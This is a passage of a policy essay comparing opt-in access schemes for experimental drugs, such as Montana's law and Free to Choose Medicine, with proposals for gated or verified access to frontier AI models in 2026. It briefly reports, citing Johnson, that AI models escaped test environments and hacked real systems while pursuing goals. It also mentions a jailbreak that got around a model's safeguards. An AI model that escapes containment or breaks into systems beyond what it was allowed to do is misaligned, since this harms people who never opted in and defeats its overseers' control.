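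The scheme depends on patients understanding what they are agreeing to, but the state chose to require little of clinics on this point. Commenters on the draft rules asked for consent forms that a twelve-year-old could read, information about the Phase I trial, a plain explanation of the right to sue that patients give up, and standards on advertising. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services rejected all four requests. It said that patients were responsible for understanding the form before they signed it, and that advertising was outside the scope of the rules.

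Federal law still bars companies from shipping unapproved drugs across state lines for sale, and Montana can't change that. Tuccille writes that the drugs will have to be made in Montana to escape federal control, although the state's act contains no such condition. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects investors to ask whether taking part is an unnecessary regulatory risk and whether the data would be good enough to show a regulator.

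The rules took effect on 25 July 2026. At that time, the first clinic was expected to open around the end of the year. By 8 September a first drug had been approved, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026), and Anzinger was predicting at least ten applications over the next year. As of early December, there was no public report of a licensed clinic treating anyone.

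### How much of the FDA to keep

Some reformers want to go beyond special routes for particular patients. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees with them that the FDA does a great deal of harm. But in *Beyond "Abolish the FDA"* (2023) he argued against abolishing it because other parts of American medicine depend on it. Insurers use FDA approval to help decide what to pay for, and the prescription system relies on the agency to decide which drugs need a doctor's signature. Without the FDA, someone else would have to decide whether people could buy opioids over the counter. Alexander preferred to keep the agency and widen the legal categories of supplements and experimental drugs, which is close in spirit to Madden's second track.

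Maxwell Tabarrok, Alex's son, replied in December 2023 with *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA*. He proposed that the FDA keep testing and labelling drugs but lose the power to ban them. An unapproved drug would carry a large warning, and companies that wanted a better label could submit their evidence.

This answers much of Alexander's point about insurance, since insurers could keep using the FDA's verdict. It also partly answers the worry that nobody would pay for trials. A company with an expensive drug would still want FDA approval, because few patients could afford the drug without insurance. The incentive would be much weaker for cheap drugs that people can buy with their own money, which are the ones most like today's supplements. The prescription problem is harder, because a warning label doesn't protect other people from the resistant bacteria that careless use of antibiotics breeds.

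The FDA has chosen to ask for fewer trials while keeping its power to refuse approval. In February 2026 two senior officials, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one main trial, with supporting evidence, would replace the traditional two as the default for approval. The law had allowed this since 1997, and the agency had already approved many drugs that way. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that doesn't work has about a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two. The supporting evidence has to make up for the weaker protection against chance results. Still, a single randomised trial protects against the selection problem that would affect TEDD.

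AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons inject into the brain, appeared to slow Huntington's disease by about 75 per cent over three years. Its developer, uniQure, had compared a dozen patients on the higher dose with matched untreated patients from a database. According to Reason's *Huntington’s patients shouldn’t need the FDA’s permission to take risks* (2026), the FDA had earlier agreed that such a comparison could support accelerated approval. In November 2025 the agency told the company that it no longer thought the comparison adequate. Jeffrey Singer argues in the article that informed patients and their doctors should be free to decide without waiting for the FDA. Many people with a fatal disease and no treatment that slows it would reasonably choose the therapy, but they would be relying on the same comparison that the FDA doubts, and the operation can't be undone.

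### What governments have tried

Early sale, payment by patients and protection from lawsuits have all been tried in some form, but TEDD, with its public records of individual patients, has not.

Japan has the best data of the three. Companies must follow their patients, a national registry helps them, and Terumo's study included the untreated comparison group that TEDD would lack. But those records are mainly for companies and regulators, and patients can't use them to compare treatments. In Montana, each review board must publish a yearly summary of serious side effects and treatment outcomes. The state added the outcomes only in the final version of the rules. They will be reported as totals, so readers can't adjust them for differences in patients' health.

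| | FTCM (2013 version) | Japan, 2014 | Right to Try Act, 2018 | Montana, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing needed first | Phase I and at least one Phase II trial | Early trials showing safety and probable benefit | Phase I, with development continuing | Phase I |
| Who may use it | Any informed patient with a prescription | Patients with the condition named in the approval | People with a life-threatening illness and no other option | Anyone who consents, with a recommendation |
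| Who decides on the drug | NIH committee | Health ministry | Company | Review board hired by the clinic |
| Who pays | Mostly patients | Mostly public insurance | Patient or company; direct costs only | Patient, at any price |
| Results reported | Individual records, open to all | Follow-up data for the regulator | Yearly counts and serious side effects | Yearly public totals, including outcomes |
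| Can those results win approval? | Yes | Yes, before a deadline | Not normally | No special route |
| What happened | Never enacted | Two products failed; none fully approved by end of 2024 | Very little use | One drug cleared; no reported patients by early December 2026 |

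## Opt-in access to frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

No American law requires a developer to get the government's approval before releasing an AI model, so an opt-in route for frontier AI would be an exception to a rule that does not yet exist. People have argued about such a rule since 2023, and in 2026 the federal government came close to enforcing one without passing it. The rule would be a form of approval regulation, under which a company cannot sell a product until a regulator has judged the required tests.

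### From the first calls to the pauses of 2026

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI systems that many people would use. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, also publicly supported approval regulation, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). That report outlined a scheme based on aircraft certification, in which a company would need permission to train a large model and would then have to pass agreed tests before deploying it. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop took the FDA as their model in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They argued that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe, both at several points during development and before sale.

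In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played this down. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that an earlier version had allowed 90 days. Taking part was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise any licensing requirement.

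Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with strong safeguards against misuse. Within days, officials learned of a jailbreak that could get round some of those safeguards. The Commerce Department restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The directive, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national. Anthropic had no way to check which users were American, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Fable was back by mid-July, with tighter safeguards that passed requests to a weaker model more often. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request.

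Developers also held models back voluntarily. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff were heavily using a stronger model that the company had no plans to release. OpenAI was slowing the release of another model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). News reports often confused this pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks.

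### Arguments over a gate for AI

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, answered Hassett with *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. His main argument extends economists' criticism of the FDA's invisible errors to a technology with far more uses. Delaying a drug harms people with one disease, while delaying a general-purpose model could slow medicine, security and most other work at once. He adds that large companies can survive a slow approval process better than start-ups, and that requiring a licence for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. The argument about delay is serious, but it depends on how long the delay lasts, and it mostly leaves out harm to people who never use the model.

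Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, also opposes an FDA for AI, but thinks the White House's actions in June may be worse. The FDA has to give technical reasons for refusing a drug, and a company can appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence the government had presented only verbally, and nobody outside knew what would make Fable safe enough to return.

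Dean Ball makes a similar complaint in *Leviathan Waking* (2026). He imagines a country without an FDA in which a company releases a valuable but dangerous drug, some patients end up in hospital, and an angry government bans the drug indefinitely. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he calls the June order a licensing regime in practice, with requirements that even the administration did not know. He wants Congress to pass a law that limits both the companies and the government, and would leave technical judgements, such as how serious a jailbreak is, to competing private bodies under public supervision. He says he is not asking for an FDA for AI. He later joined OpenAI to work on its policy, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

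*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the closest study of whether the FDA's methods would work for AI. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA. He and Ezell examine what makes approval workable for drugs and find that AI lacks much of it. They take no position on whether approval is good drug policy.

A drug is a fixed molecule, so a regulator can pool the experience of thousands of people who took the same thing. A model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is hard to say when it has become a new product. Fable raised this problem when it came back in July with different safeguards. Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for, and they can define liver damage, measure it and estimate its probability. Nobody can give reliable odds for many of the harms that people fear from AI, and there may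 be others that nobody has thought of. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly try what they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

They don't conclude that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules for AI could teach regulators what they need to know. They acknowledge that the worst mistakes made while learning this way may be impossible to recover from. An opt-in track would make this problem worse, since it would rely on less testing before release and more learning afterwards.

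### Madden's design, part by part

Nobody appears to have published an application of Madden's design to AI, so this version is a reconstruction. If Congress required frontier models to go through many months of testing before approval, an opt-in track would let a developer offer a model once it had passed an early set of tests. Adults who accepted the risks could use it while the remaining tests continued.

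The early drug trials would correspond to tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some of the later testing that drugs need would be less necessary for AI models, because a programmer can often tell within minutes whether a model's code runs, while a patient may never know whether a drug helped. A Phase I trial exposes a few dozen volunteers, and if the drug is dangerous, they are usually the only ones it hurts. Tests of AI models have sometimes affected people who had not volunteered. Johnson reports that during the summer of 2026 models from several leading companies escaped their test environments, and that some of them hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal.

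The patient's signed consent would become the consent of a user whose identity the company had verified. This works well for some risks, since a user can knowingly accept that a new model may give bad advice or delete files. R Street Institute's *Overcoming Paternalistic Barriers to Personalized Medicine in the AI Age* comes closest to this idea in print. It suggests that lawmakers could require special consent from people who use AI for medical advice without a doctor. The institute thinks that accepting the risk would settle many liability questions. It might settle those between the user and the company, but a user can't waive someone else's right to sue.

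Checking who users are serves a different purpose from obtaining their consent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes letting anyone use weak models anonymously, requiring users of stronger models to register, and limiting frontier models to vetted organisations with suitable purposes, with full logging. Madden wanted to move the decision from the regulator to the patient, but under this scheme someone other than the user still decides, because the danger of the strongest models lies mostly in what a user might do to other people.

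The prescribing doctor has no obvious counterpart in AI. Carpenter and Ezell point out that licensed prescribers and the threat of lawsuits control how people use a drug after approval, and that the equivalents for AI are still at an early stage. An employer's security team could do part of the doctor's job for employees, but someone using a model at home would have no one to do it.

A public record of what users did with the model and what went wrong would take the place of TEDD. It would share TEDD's selection problem and have a worse one, which is that some harms would be hard to trace to the model. A doctor can see that a patient has been harmed, but when a model helps someone commit fraud, the victim may not know that AI was involved and the user has every reason to hide it. Developers would have to report from their own logs, and present rules on this have gaps. The Institute for Law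 & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It warns that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events, while the European duty to report also has important limits. Follow-up is weak even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 31 per cent of their commitments to do further studies.

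Finally, the NIH committee's power to remove a drug would become a power to withdraw a model. The Fable episode showed that this can happen fast, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off worldwide. Withdrawal doesn't work once the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it, are public, because copies stay in use whatever the regulator decides. The same is true if someone steals the weights, whereas a failed drug in storage is usually harmless.

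*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes three things a regulator could control: the training of a model, the release of its weights, and access through the developer's own service. User consent makes sense only for the third. A model that is stolen or escapes during training can harm people before there are any users to ask, and a person who downloads public weights can pass them to someone who never agreed to any conditions.

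### Harm to people who did not opt in

An invented example shows why consent is not enough. Suppose early access to a model is worth $1,000 to a user and brings risks to that user worth $100, but each user also adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that costs other people $5 billion. The user will opt in, because $1,000 is more than $100. Society gains only if the benefit also covers the expected harm to others, which is $5,000 (one-millionth of $5 billion), so in this case it loses.

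| Illustrative figures, per user | Disaster costs $5 billion | Disaster costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risk to the user | −$100 | −$100 |
| User's net gain | $900 | $900 |
| Expected harm to others | −$5,000 | −$100 |
| Net result for everyone | −$4,100 | $800 |

The user makes the same choice in both columns, but it is bad for society in the first and good in the second. If the odds of a disaster are one in a million, society breaks even when the disaster would cost $900 million. The user's consent doesn't show which case applies, however well the user understands the form. With most drugs the potential harm to other people is small, which is why Madden could leave so much to the patient.

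Using a model can also help people who did not opt in. A security engineer who finds a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who relies on it. In the first column, early access is worthwhile only if the average user brings other people more than $4,100 of such benefits. Some engineers would bring far more, and a criminal would bring none. This is a good reason to give early access to people whose work protects others. Chilson, who opposes a gate for everyone, agrees that it is reasonable for cyber defenders to get powerful tools early. But access would then depend on what users will do with the model, and hardly at all on their willingness to take a risk.

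The public record could show which column we are in, but only slowly. If the true chance of disaster were one in a million per user, the first million users would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. For a disaster costing $5 billion, early access breaks even when the chance is about one in 5.6 million per user. We would need about 17 million users without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was lower than that, and by then the model would be in general use. These figures also assume that each user's risk is independent, which is too optimistic because a jailbreak that one person publishes will work for many others.

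### How much waiting an opt-in track would save

Conko and Madden hoped to bring drugs to patients up to eight years sooner. The June order asks developers to give the government access for about 30 days at most. Chilson notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while AI models often last 10 to 15 months. A month therefore matters more for a model than for a drug, though it is only 7 to 10 per cent of the model's life.

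In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that every week of delay hurts developers, because they have only a few months after release to earn good margins before competitors catch up. Users lose much less, since most can keep using the previous model, whereas a dying patient may have no earlier drug to fall back on. Users would lose more if a model could help find a treatment for that patient, or if Congress created an approval process that took a year. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, described in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), would not directly affect ordinary users, because it concerns how soon a developer may use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

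A more basic problem is that Madden's scheme removes a regulator's veto, but in most of the 2026 cases the developer held the model back. An opt-in law would not have given anyone Mythos Preview or the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using, just as right-to-try laws do little for a patient when the drug company declines to supply the drug. It could have helped with Fable, because if Anthropic had already verified its users, it could have kept the model running for Americans.

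### Utah's pilot and verified access

Utah has come closest to letting people opt in to AI that is still being tested. In a state pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common medicines. Like Free to Choose Medicine, the pilot lets patients use something new while evidence about it is still being collected. Consent suits this use unusually well because a wrongly renewed prescription mostly harms the person who asked for it. Unlike Madden's plan, the pilot covers medicines that are already approved, so only the prescriber is experimental.

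A state that let an AI issue new prescriptions could, unlike in the general case, keep a doctor involved and reduce that doctor's role in steps. For example, a physician might have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th. Checking this many cases would give only modest reassurance. If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and if the first 500 contained none, it could still be as high as 0.6 per cent.

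The closest equivalent for frontier models is verified access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets people who verify their identity use its models more freely for defensive security work. As in Madden's scheme, some people get a product they know is unusually risky, or a fuller version of it, before or without general release. But the company chooses who gets access, and it can refuse anyone or change its rules.

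Neither programme has a TEDD. Each developer sees how its verified users behave and decides what to publish, so outsiders can't compare the benefits with the incidents. Anthropic has allowed some independent checking by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access like that of its own employees. They can examine a model before its public release, but this doesn't provide a public record of what happened when people used it.
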